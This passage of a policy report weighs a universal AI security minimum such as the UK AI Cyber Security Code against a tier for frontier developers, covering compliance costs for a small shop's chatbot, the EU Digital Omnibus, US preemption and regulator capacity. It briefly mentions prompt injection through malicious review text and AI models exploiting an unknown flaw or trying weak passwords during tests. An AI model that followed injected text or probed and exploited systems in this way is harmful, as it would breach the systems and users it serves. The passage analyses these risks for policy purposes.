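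DSIT's risk assessment gives a rough idea of how far these results carry over to AI. It lists 32 vulnerabilities: 6 are ordinary software flaws, 11 exist only because of AI, and 15 belong to both categories. About two-thirds are therefore problems that security teams already knew, such as weak access controls and late updates, and evidence from other software should apply to them reasonably well. DeepSeek's open database and the McDonald's chatbot's password are examples. However, the assessment does not rank the vulnerabilities by importance, so the 11 that exist only because of AI could account for most of the eventual harm.

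We can learn almost nothing from Cyber Essentials about those 11, which include theft of a model through its answers and malicious instructions in its inputs. Another reason for caution is that the 2015 study assumed attackers with commodity tools, and those tools are improving. OpenAI's models found and used an unknown flaw during a test, and a scheme that depends on installing updates offers no direct protection against such a flaw until someone has written a fix. The old evidence still looks sound for the Claude models, which mostly tried weak passwords and open endpoints.

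### What a minimum leaves untouched

None of the eight incidents involves a foreign state stealing a laboratory's model weights. Basic controls would make such a theft more expensive and riskier, but stopping it takes the higher RAND security levels, which the Code does not require.

Prompt injection has no complete technical fix, and the Code seems to allow for problems like it. Under provision 3.2, a developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the deployer, who must tell the users. The supplier's warning would help the furniture shop if it came early enough, because the owner could then decide not to let the chatbot issue refunds. Passing the warning on to customers would help less, because someone asking about a late sofa can hardly defend the shop's system against malicious text in a product review.

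The Code does not cover harm that people do with AI. Better security would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but it would not stop someone from opening an account and asking the model for help.

Noncompliance may be the most important limit on what a universal minimum would stop at ordinary firms. Cyber Essentials is cheaper to follow than the AI Code would be and more than ten years older, but in DSIT's latest survey 5% of businesses said they adhered to it. In the same survey, 24% reported having controls in all five areas, whether or not they had heard of the scheme. Firms may also be unaware of the AI guidance that exists. In late 2025, a large travel company told interviewers that the government needed to establish a standard framework for AI, although the government had published one months earlier.

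Customers and insurers seem to persuade firms better than guidance does. In a year, the share of large businesses that hold Cyber Essentials rose from 21% to 35%, and the share of small businesses rose from 5% to 12%. Over the same period, the share of large businesses that require it of their suppliers rose from 10% to 26%. One small technology firm said it was looking into certification purely because clients were asking. Small companies often supply larger ones, as Such and colleagues point out, and expose their customers' data when their own security fails. If big buyers also demanded compliance with the AI Code, the furniture shop's supplier might adopt it to win a contract with a department store, and the shop would get a safer chatbot without asking for it. So far, only 3% of all businesses require even Cyber Essentials of their suppliers.

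## What a universal minimum costs small developers and deployers

Few British firms follow even Cyber Essentials, and cost is one likely reason. Hardly anyone has estimated what complying with the UK's AI Code would cost. In its 2024 consultation, DSIT asked organisations whether the baseline requirements would have financial implications for them. Of the 65 that answered, 62% said yes, 15% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT also asked for data, but of the 35 that expected costs and added comments, very few gave any figures.

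The 62% therefore represents about 40 organisations that expected to spend something, whether £200 or £2 million. Many of their comments were about people rather than money. They doubted they had the staff or expertise, and a few thought experts would be hard to find.

The trade association techUK wrote in its consultation response, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), that it was "not best placed" to answer the cost question. Most of its members are small or medium-sized, and it passed on their complaints. One member called the record-keeping for developers overly burdensome, though others thought the same records critical for audits. Another member objected to agreeing incident procedures in contracts with users, because a cloud service normally offers every customer the same contract.

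DSIT accepted that new requirements bring costs but argued that the impact of a successful attack outweighs them. Whether that is true for a small firm depends on how much work the Code creates.

### The Code's requirements for a shop with twelve staff

The furniture shop bought its chatbot, so it counts as a deployer under the Code. Of the Code's 49 requirements, 36 apply to deployers. Seven of those matter only in particular circumstances, such as when a firm uses a poorly documented model or shuts a system down. The table covers the other 29.

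| What the shop must do | Provisions | What the supplier can do | What is left for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach staff about AI threats | 1.1, 1.1.1, 1.2 | Provide material | A short briefing, updated as threats change |
| Record the chatbot's purpose, analyse threats, choose controls | 2.1, 3.1, 3.1.1, 3.1.3 | Share its own analysis | Needs expert help |
| Make the chatbot withstand attacks and check its inputs | 2.2, 5.4.1 | Nearly everything | Very little |
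| Check the supplier and outside components | 2.4, 2.7 | Answer questions, show test reports | Needs expert help to judge the answers |
| Limit what the chatbot can read and do | 2.6 | Set the permissions | Decide what the chatbot needs |
| Keep an inventory and track versions | 5.1, 5.2 | Track versions | List the assets |
| Protect data and control access | 5.4, 6.1 | Secure its own servers | Manage staff accounts and passwords |
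| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | 6.4 | Supply a template | Publish it and read the messages |
| Write and test incident and recovery plans | 5.3, 6.5 | Restore the chatbot | Decide who switches it off and who tells customers |
| Re-run evaluations on the released model | 7.3 | Everything | Needs expert help if the supplier refuses |
| Test before launch | 9.2 | Simulate attacks | Try ordinary questions |
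| Tell customers about data use, limits, threats and updates | 3.2, 7.4, 10.1, 10.2, 10.2.1, 10.2.2, 11.1 | Write most of the text | Publish it |
| Log what the system and its users do | 12.1 | Nearly everything | Check that logging is on |

The owner could do much of this in a few days without special knowledge. The inventory would list the chatbot, its instructions, the order records and the connection between them. A vulnerability disclosure policy can be one web page that tells people where to report security flaws.

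The owner cannot analyse threats, judge the supplier's answers, re-run evaluations or simulate attacks. For example, the Code recommends that the threat analysis cover membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Someone who sells sofas is unlikely to know how to assess that risk.

The supplier could take on most of this expert work. Under the UK government's definitions, a business that deploys AI for other organisations under contract is also a deployer, so the software company and the shop both have the duty to re-run evaluations. If the company spends £10,000 on them and has 500 customers, the cost is £20 per customer. If each shop hired its own evaluator, the shops would pay for the same work 500 times.

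The Code requires developers to test what they release, but only recommends that they share the findings with deployers and hand over their documentation. A software company could therefore comply while withholding test results that a shop needs in order to comply itself. Requiring both would cost suppliers little, since they already have the documents.

If the shop had the model retrained on old customer emails, it would become a developer and take on most of the remaining 13 requirements as well. That alone is a good reason for very small firms to avoid retraining, and the security risk of putting customer emails into a model is another.

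### Why the same work costs a small firm more

Suppose the owner spends 40 hours on the Code at £25 an hour and hires a security consultant for two and a half days at £800 a day. The first year costs

40 × £25 + 2.5 × £800 = £3,000,

or £250 for each of the twelve staff. A retail chain with 1,200 staff and a similar chatbot has more people to train and more systems to list. Even if its bill were ten times as high, it would pay £25 per member of staff, a tenth of the shop's figure. Much of the work depends on the number of AI systems rather than the number of people.

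Real prices follow the same pattern. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the price of a basic Cyber Essentials certificate as £320 before tax for a firm with up to nine employees, £440 for one with 10 to 49, and up to £600 for the largest. The shop would pay about £37 per employee and the 1,200-person chain 50p. A fee schedule by Philpott, Reeves and Cross (2020) for IASME, which runs the scheme, was last revised in May 2026. It splits the shop's £440 into £245 for the assessment platform and £195 for the assessor, which is enough to have a questionnaire marked but not to have any problems fixed.

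Certification to ISO/IEC 27001 is far more expensive. *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from the accountancy body ICAEW, puts the cost at about £6,000 for a micro business and £30,000 for a large organisation. That is about £667 per employee for a firm with nine staff and £25 for one with 1,200. The AI Code requires no certificate, so these prices are only a guide to what a small firm might pay if its customers began to demand one.

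DSIT's comparison with the cost of an attack ignores how likely an attack is. If a breach would cost the shop £30,000, spending £3,000 a year pays off only if it cuts the yearly chance of a breach by at least ten percentage points, for example from 15% to 5%. In the government's 2024 breaches survey, the average cost of a firm's most disruptive breach or attack was about £1,205. Most of those incidents were phishing, and a leaked customer database would cost much more. Even so, the government's argument looks optimistic for a small firm with a harmless chatbot.

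The £3,000 is easier to justify when customers' losses are included. Suppose a breach also costs each of the shop's 6,000 customers £10 in time and trouble. The total loss is then £90,000, and the £3,000 is worth spending if it cuts the chance of a breach by 3.3 percentage points. The shop bears only a third of that loss, so its incentive to prevent a breach is weak, as is a laboratory's incentive to guard its model weights.

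### Official estimates for compulsory rules

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost manufacturers up to €29 billion in total, or about 2% of the market's turnover of about €1,485 billion. It expected the Act to save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year in incident costs. The savings are much less certain than the costs, because they depend on how many attacks the rules would stop. The 2% is also an average, so it doesn't show how the burden differs between a multinational and a firm with one product.

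The estimates for the AI Act's high-risk rules vary more. The Commission's 2021 proposal put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The study behind the proposal estimated that a company without a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to build one and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a software company with 20 staff, the initial cost would be at least €9,650 per person.

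The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued in 2021 that a small firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, some of whom had worked on the Commission's study, replied that many companies already had a quality management system and that most AI was not high-risk. Both points are fair, but a start-up whose only product ranks job applicants probably has no quality management system, and everything it sells is high-risk.

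These figures are poor evidence about the cost of a security minimum because the high-risk rules also cover data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping, and a company cannot easily separate out the cost of security. The figures are more useful as a warning that an estimate for one product can miss the larger cost of setting up the organisation behind it. For the UK Code, that would mean the cost of finding someone who understands AI security.

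### Ways to lighten the load

Legislators and standards bodies can reduce the cost without exempting anyone, and the UK Code already does so in several ways. However, its allowance for cost applies only to a deployer's choice of controls, not to the duties to keep an inventory, publish a disclosure policy and write an incident plan. A shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours therefore has to produce the same documents as one whose chatbot issues refunds. techUK's members proposed letting firms decide how the Code applies according to the risk of each system. That would help the first shop, but careless firms could use it as an excuse to do too little.

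Firms can get guidance for free. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through several examples, and Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025) lists two of them. One is an organisation that builds a chatbot on an outside provider's language model, much like the shop's supplier. The other is a mid-sized software company that retrains an openly available model. NCSC Ireland (2026), the Irish government's cyber security centre, also works through an example of a public-facing chatbot, although the organisation in it is a government department. ETSI publishes its standard for free, so a firm can read what it has to do before deciding whether to pay for help.

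None of this supplies the missing expertise. DSIT commissioned a market study and found a significant number of British companies selling services that match parts of the Code. The shop could hire one of them, but the consultant's fee is already the largest part of its £3,000.

Supplier attestations would help more. The software company would sign a statement listing the provisions it meets, attach its test results, and send the same document to every customer. The shop could use this document to help address provision 2.7, which requires it to check its supplier and recommends ensuring that the supplier follows the Code. A false statement would also give the shop grounds for a claim. The method depends on somebody checking the statements occasionally, which is one reason ETSI's planned evaluation guidance could matter more to small firms than to large ones.

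Some laws reduce penalties instead of duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, micro and small enterprises must still report incidents, but authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning. This seems a sensible compromise, since a firm with only one technician may have nobody on duty when an incident occurs.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU has tried several of these methods at once. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. According to its recitals, those duties were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

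| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI output for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys |
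| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

Systems on the market before the high-risk duties begin are otherwise exempt until their makers change the design significantly. This spares small firms the cost of reworking old products, but it also gives every firm a reason to release early and avoid significant design changes.

The Omnibus also lets smaller firms submit simplified technical documentation on a form that the Commission will design, and the bodies that assess products must accept it. A firm's size now affects how elaborate its quality management system must be. Small and medium-sized firms without linked or partner companies may simplify parts of that system further, an option previously open only to the smallest firms. All firms must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before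 they had to ensure it.

Some of the relief extends to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses but have fewer than 750 employees. They get simplified documentation and lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small mid-caps now face whichever is lower, as smaller firms already did. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

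A separate EU measure would set the limit for mid-caps at 1,000 employees, according to MLex's *New 'small mid-cap company' category backed by EU lawmakers in committee* (2026). The higher limit would not automatically apply to the AI Act, which refers to an earlier definition. Still, the definition of a firm that needs special treatment tends to broaden. Legislators extended the relief to mid-caps partly so that growing companies would not suddenly face the rules for large ones, but companies that outgrow any higher limit would have the same problem.

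ACT, which lobbies for app developers, wanted more from the AI Omnibus. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) welcomes the simplified documents but points out that a later deadline does not reduce the eventual cost of compliance, which it puts at hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. It also doubts that there will be enough approved assessors by December 2027. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding, so the group does not speak only for small firms. ACT's estimate is much higher than the Commission's figure for a single system and probably includes the cost of a new quality management system.

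The delay may save some money, because a company that builds its procedures before the standards exist may have to build them twice. The rules for general-purpose models rarely apply to a firm that builds an app on someone else's model, so ACT's other complaint, that the Omnibus leaves those rules unchanged, matters less to most of its members than ACT suggests.

The Omnibus formally leaves the level of protection unchanged. A provider of any size must still apply the rigour needed to make its high-risk system comply. Legislators could therefore cut paperwork and fines, but a small company whose recruitment tool is vulnerable to attack must still fix it.

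### Who pays when small firms are exempt

An outright exemption would go further. The best argument against it is that a firm's number of employees is a poor measure of the damage it can do. Suppose the shop's chatbot supplier also has twelve staff but serves 500 shops, each with 6,000 customer addresses. A breach at the supplier could expose three million addresses, 500 times as many as a breach at the shop. A rule that exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees would exempt both businesses.

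The exemption might not save money overall. If the supplier has no duties, each careful shop has to investigate it separately. At five hours each, 500 shops would spend 2,500 hours, whereas the supplier might document its security once in 200 hours. Large customers would send their own questionnaires anyway, as they increasingly do with Cyber Essentials, and the exempt supplier would have to answer each in a different format. Shops that could not afford to investigate would take the risk, and their customers would bear the losses if something went wrong.

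The argument for exempting deployers is stronger. The shop can reduce its risk considerably by limiting what the chatbot can read, and most of the other documents add little if the supplier has done its work. A burdensome list of requirements may also push small firms towards informal use. An owner who finds the Code too much trouble might drop the chatbot while staff keep pasting customers' emails into a free one on their phones, which is probably worse.

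Some of techUK's members doubted that a voluntary code would influence the firms that need it most, and noted that organisations had ignored other voluntary schemes. If they are right, the present Code already exempts any firm that chooses to ignore it, and careful small firms bear costs that their careless competitors avoid. A short compulsory list of requirements might treat careful small firms more fairly than a long voluntary one.

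### What a tier costs the firms it covers

A capability tier concentrates the expense on a few companies. If twelve frontier developers each spent £20 million a year on the extra duties, the total would be £240 million. For a laboratory with £10 billion in revenue, £20 million is 0.2% of revenue, the same share as £3,000 spent on the Code by a shop with £1.5 million in revenue. The laboratory also has a security department to do the work, while the shop's owner would have to learn about AI security first.

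Even if the laboratory passed on the whole cost, a customer paying £100 a month for a chatbot would pay about 20p more. But isolated networks and strict limits on access also slow down researchers, and a laboratory that expects its rivals to move faster may mind the delay more than the £20 million cost.

For a start-up that reached the frontier after raising £100 million, the same duties would use up a fifth of that money every year. The American revenue thresholds would spare it most of the duties. The EU would still expect full security, which would burden the start-up more but keep everyone else safer.

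Across the economy, a universal minimum could easily cost more than a tier. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees. If 300,000 of them used AI and each spent £3,000 on the Code, the first year would cost £900 million, nearly four times the bill for the twelve laboratories. Most of that money would go to businesses repeating one another's work. If 1,000 software suppliers each spent £50,000 on the expert tasks and left each customer with about £500 of paperwork, the total would fall to £200 million.

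## Does a universal minimum displace safeguards for frontier models?

A universal minimum and a capability tier mostly impose costs on different companies, so they hardly compete for funds, but a minimum may displace frontier safeguards in other ways. Legislators who spend their limited time on a minimum may never pass a frontier law. Laboratories and courts may treat the minimum as sufficient. Congress may pass a weak federal rule that overrides stronger state rules. A regulator with thousands of ordinary firms to check may have no staff available to examine a laboratory.

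### Britain's missing frontier bill

Britain has a universal minimum but no capability tier, so it is the obvious place to look for displacement. In 2024 the new Labour government promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. DSIT repeated the promise in January 2025, in the document that introduced the final Code. The bill was meant to build on commitments laboratories made at summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and strengthen what is now the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, had also said he would legislate to make frontier laboratories release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

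The bill never appeared. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, was still asking in November 2025 when the government would publish a consultation on it. On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology, which is the usual argument for such a bill. He then announced plans for handling AI incidents, more help for departments in fixing software flaws, and possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but he did not announce a frontier bill.

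On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea, saying that no country could pass such a law alone and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release.

The UK introduced a universal minimum but no frontier tier, which is consistent with displacement. But the Code is voluntary, so it used none of the parliamentary time that a bill would have needed. It did use officials' time, though DSIT ran its frontier work as a separate programme.

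Ministers themselves give other explanations. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin reports that officials also fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. That access is valuable, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos models early.

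The fear is plausible but may be exaggerated. Elle Smith, who opposes giving ministers broad powers over foreign AI companies, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Several other EU digital laws might also cause delays, so the four-percentage-point difference probably overstates the effect of the EU's binding frontier law alone. However, the institute's early access is more fragile than the country's access to products because it depends on the laboratories' goodwill.

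Worry about access explains the refusal in December 2026 better than the delay in 2025. By March 2026 the government cared more about building up national AI capabilities than about safety, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026). The AI minister said at the time that the institute needed no further statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong.

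A change of prime minister then interrupted whatever work was left. Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June, leaving Andy Burnham as his likely successor (Chatham House, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026). Burnham's government soon disbanded DSIT, the ministry that had written the Code and promised the bill (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). These events came too late to explain the first two years of delay. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

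The best evidence for displacement is a parliamentary answer from February 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, listed existing laws, a voluntary code for software and the global AI security standard that DSIT had helped to write. The question would have been harder to answer without that standard. But it was a question about cyber security, so the standard was a natural thing to mention. When Reynolds argued against a frontier law, he relied on sector regulators instead, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The Code probably made the lack of a frontier bill a little easier to defend, but it seems unlikely to have caused it.

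Experience in other legislatures gives little support to the idea that lawmakers have time for only one kind of rule. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and the Cyber Resilience Act, its universal minimum for digital products, four months later. California's governor vetoed a frontier bill in 2024, when the state had no AI security minimum that could have displaced it.

In Britain, a general law has even helped advance frontier proposals. Some MPs tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers close data centres when an AI system poses a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government's own October clause would let ministers make developers test their models and penalise those that refuse, according to Elle Smith. If an energy company used a laboratory's model, the laboratory might count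 as a critical supplier.

That clause could displace safeguards more subtly, because ministers can now say they have acted. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that no single approach is enough and wants several measures, including targeted laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

### What happens at the top when the bottom rises

Economists have studied how a minimum quality standard affects the firms already above it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) considers two firms that each choose a quality and then compete on price. Suppose developing a product of quality s costs s²/2 and each extra copy costs nothing. A consumer whose taste for quality is t gains ts − p from buying at price p, and tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

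Call the upper firm's quality H and the lower firm's L. Once both have set their best prices, their revenues are

upper firm: 4H²(H − L) ÷ (4H − L)²

lower firm: HL(H − L) ÷ (4H − L)².

Each firm chooses the quality that maximizes its revenue minus development costs. Without a minimum, they choose 0.253 and 0.048. The table compares this outcome with the one under a legal minimum of 0.08.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 0.08 |
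|---|---|---|
| Lower firm's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| Upper firm's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| Lower firm's price | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Upper firm's price | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Share of consumers who buy | 79% | 81% |
| Lower firm's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| Upper firm's profit | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The minimum makes the two products more alike, so the firms compete harder on price. The upper firm responds by improving its product slightly to stand apart, but it still has to charge less than before.

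A stricter minimum can have the opposite effect. If the minimum exceeds about 0.096, the lower firm loses money and leaves the market. With no rival, the upper firm then maximizes its profit at a quality of 0.25, down from its original 0.253, and sells to only half of consumers. So a minimum that small suppliers cannot afford could lower quality at the top and reduce choice.

Tommaso Valletti (2000) found the opposite effect on welfare in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*. Firms in his model choose how much to sell instead of what to charge, which may better suit laboratories with a limited supply of chips. Even a mild minimum reduces total welfare, the combined gains of consumers and firms. With the same tastes and costs as above, raising the lower quality from 0.090 to 0.12 cuts welfare by about 2%, because the extra development cost outweighs what consumers gain. The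 upper firm's quality rises only from 0.252 to 0.253. The two economists disagree about whether a minimum is worth having, but it doesn't lower the quality of the best product in either model while both firms stay in business.

The economic models apply reasonably well to two companies selling chatbots to furniture shops, if the shops can judge quality, though many cannot. They apply badly to the security of model weights. In the models, the higher-quality firm improves its product because buyers will pay for the improvement. A laboratory's customers have little reason to pay extra for security that protects other people from whoever might steal the weights, and a universal minimum does not change that.

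Courts can also make a minimum sufficient, though judges do not automatically accept common practice as adequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although the industry did not generally carry them. A laboratory that followed the UK Code could similarly lose a negligence case.

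A universal minimum could weaken frontier safeguards if legislators let compliance with it limit a laboratory's liability. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow recognised security frameworks a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. If a state extended this defence to thefts of model weights and accepted EN 304 223 as proof of good security, a laboratory could choose its own "proportionate" protections and escape liability for the harm a thief did. A legislature could prevent this by excluding weight theft from the defence, much as the EU lets compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act count towards its rules for high-risk systems but not towards Article 55.

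### When federal law cancels state law

Federal law can displace state law as a floor, which lets states add stronger rules, or as a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress required frontier developers only to publish a description of their security. Illinois could keep its yearly audits if that requirement were a floor. A ceiling would end them, so a law meant to protect the public would leave it less protected.

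Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to restrict state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans proposed similar language in November. That proposal did not become law.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told federal lawyers to challenge those laws in court, but it could not repeal them. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal move of this kind since the order, argues that no president or agency can repeal state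 AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered a bipartisan draft bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*), so it was aimed more at laws like SB 53 than at rules on how businesses use AI. In return, frontier laboratories would have undergone audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026),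 and a safety group said that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act the following month.

| Proposal | Could states go further? | What would replace their laws? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the 2025 budget bill | No, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it |
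| Republican language, November 2025 | No | No frontier duties | Not enacted |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Yes, unless a court strikes a law down | Nothing directly | Signed, but repealed no state law |
| Draft of June 2026 | Not on AI development, for three years | Audits of frontier laboratories | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Not on the catastrophic risks it covers | Tiered frontier duties | In committee |
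| Senate draft, September 2026 | No, as reported | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Apparently yes, since its sponsor calls it a floor | Tiered frontier duties | Outlined |

None of these proposals would create a security minimum for the furniture shop or its supplier. State frontier laws have been threatened by bans that offered nothing in return and by federal tiers that might be weaker than the state ones. The 2025 ban was the more dangerous kind of threat, because it would have taken effect before California's governor signed SB 53 and ended the state's experiment before it produced any of the evidence that Ziosi and her co-authors hope federal legislators will use.

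A federal tier could be stronger than the state laws even if it barred states from setting stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator adjust its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), whereas California has to amend its statute. But a federal ceiling could prevent New York's financial regulator from turning the duty to describe security into a firmer requirement.

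A universal minimum could still weaken safeguards for frontier models, as critics fear. Suppose a future Congress required every AI company to follow NIST's basic controls and cancelled all state laws "relating to AI security". SB 53's duty to describe and follow protections for model weights might be cancelled too, even though nobody had voted to weaken frontier security. A sentence preserving stronger state duties for frontier developers would prevent that. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible.

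### Who would do the checking

A shortage of regulators' time is a more realistic worry, because few people can judge a laboratory's defences. The bodies responsible for the current rules differ greatly in what they can do.

| Rules | Who checks | Resources and limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Code | Nobody | The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists but is not a regulator |
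| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 12 sector regulators | Existing staff know their sectors, not necessarily AI |
| EU upper tier | AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025 for all its work; can demand information, test models and seek fines |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | National authorities | Resources vary by country; they check products, not the protection of weights |
| California | Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | The office also handles wildfires and earthquakes; no routine right to inspect |
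| New York, from 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Developers share the cost; the department can make rules |
| Illinois | The state, with private auditors from 2028 | Developers share the state's costs and hire the auditors |

A compulsory minimum could use up scarce regulatory staff. Suppose, for example, that 300,000 British businesses used AI and a regulator visited 1% of them each year for two days each. That would take 6,000 staff days, or about 27 people working 220 days a year. Examining twelve laboratories for 300 days each would take 3,600 staff days, or about 16 people.

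If the AI Security Institute checked compliance with the universal minimum as well as testing frontier models, the visits alone would occupy more than a quarter of its specialists and delay the testing. The institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025, according to the debate in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Asking a furniture shop about its passwords would also be a poor use of an expert on bioweapon evaluations.

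Governments can keep a universal minimum from taking resources away from frontier oversight by giving the two jobs to different bodies. When Britain made security rules for consumer devices compulsory, it assigned enforcement to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which has no role in testing frontier models. Charging AI laboratories for their own supervision, as New York will, also helps because the funding for that work then doesn't depend on how many other businesses the state inspects.

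The EU has been less careful about this separation. In its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as the models themselves. That makes sense if a company's chatbot and model share a fault, but the officials who judge whether a laboratory could keep out a criminal syndicate may also have to deal with complaints about its consumer apps.

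### How a minimum can help a tier

A universal minimum might help frontier safeguards, because some failures at AI laboratories are ordinary security lapses. DeepSeek left a database without a password, and Anthropic's test machines were online when they should have been offline. A regulator would struggle to judge a laboratory's plan for resisting foreign spies if the laboratory could not show that its test machines were disconnected.

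A minimum would also create regular work for security testers. If 1,000 software suppliers each paid £10,000 a year for an assessment, the market would be worth £10 million, enough to employ perhaps 100 people at £100,000 each, including overheads. Some would learn the harder work that frontier audits require. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, meaning independent checks of this kind. But an assessor who has spent years on chatbot permissions would still have much to learn before judging an isolated network, so laboratories would benefit slowly.

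SB 53 offers a more direct link, because a large developer that cited EN 304 223 in its framework would have to follow it.

There is no clear sign that laboratories have taken this route. Neither Google DeepMind's 2025 framework nor Anthropic's third-level protections were based on the ETSI text, but both came before ETSI adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025, so they are weak evidence of what laboratories will do now. A laboratory also has reason not to cite the standard, because doing so would create dozens of new ways to break its own framework and many business customers already ask for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate instead. Demand from European buyers could change that.

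### Whether frontier laws crowd out general ones

Concern about frontier models can also displace the universal minimum, and there are some signs of this in Britain. The promised update of the UK Code had not appeared by May 2026, and in the October statement Narayan urged every business to take responsibility for its security but did not mention the Code. Meanwhile, MPs and ministers were discussing shutdown powers, loss of control and a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which the government declined to support, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. However, the summer's incidents and the end of DSIT could explain the neglect of the Code just as well as a shortage of attention could.

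The EU has also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems while enforcing those for the most capable models. But the delay came from unfinished technical standards, so there is little sign that frontier enforcement caused it.

Frontier laws have displaced other rules only narrowly so far. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 only where they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's general data security law still requires a furniture shop in the state to protect its customers' personal information, whatever model its chatbot uses.
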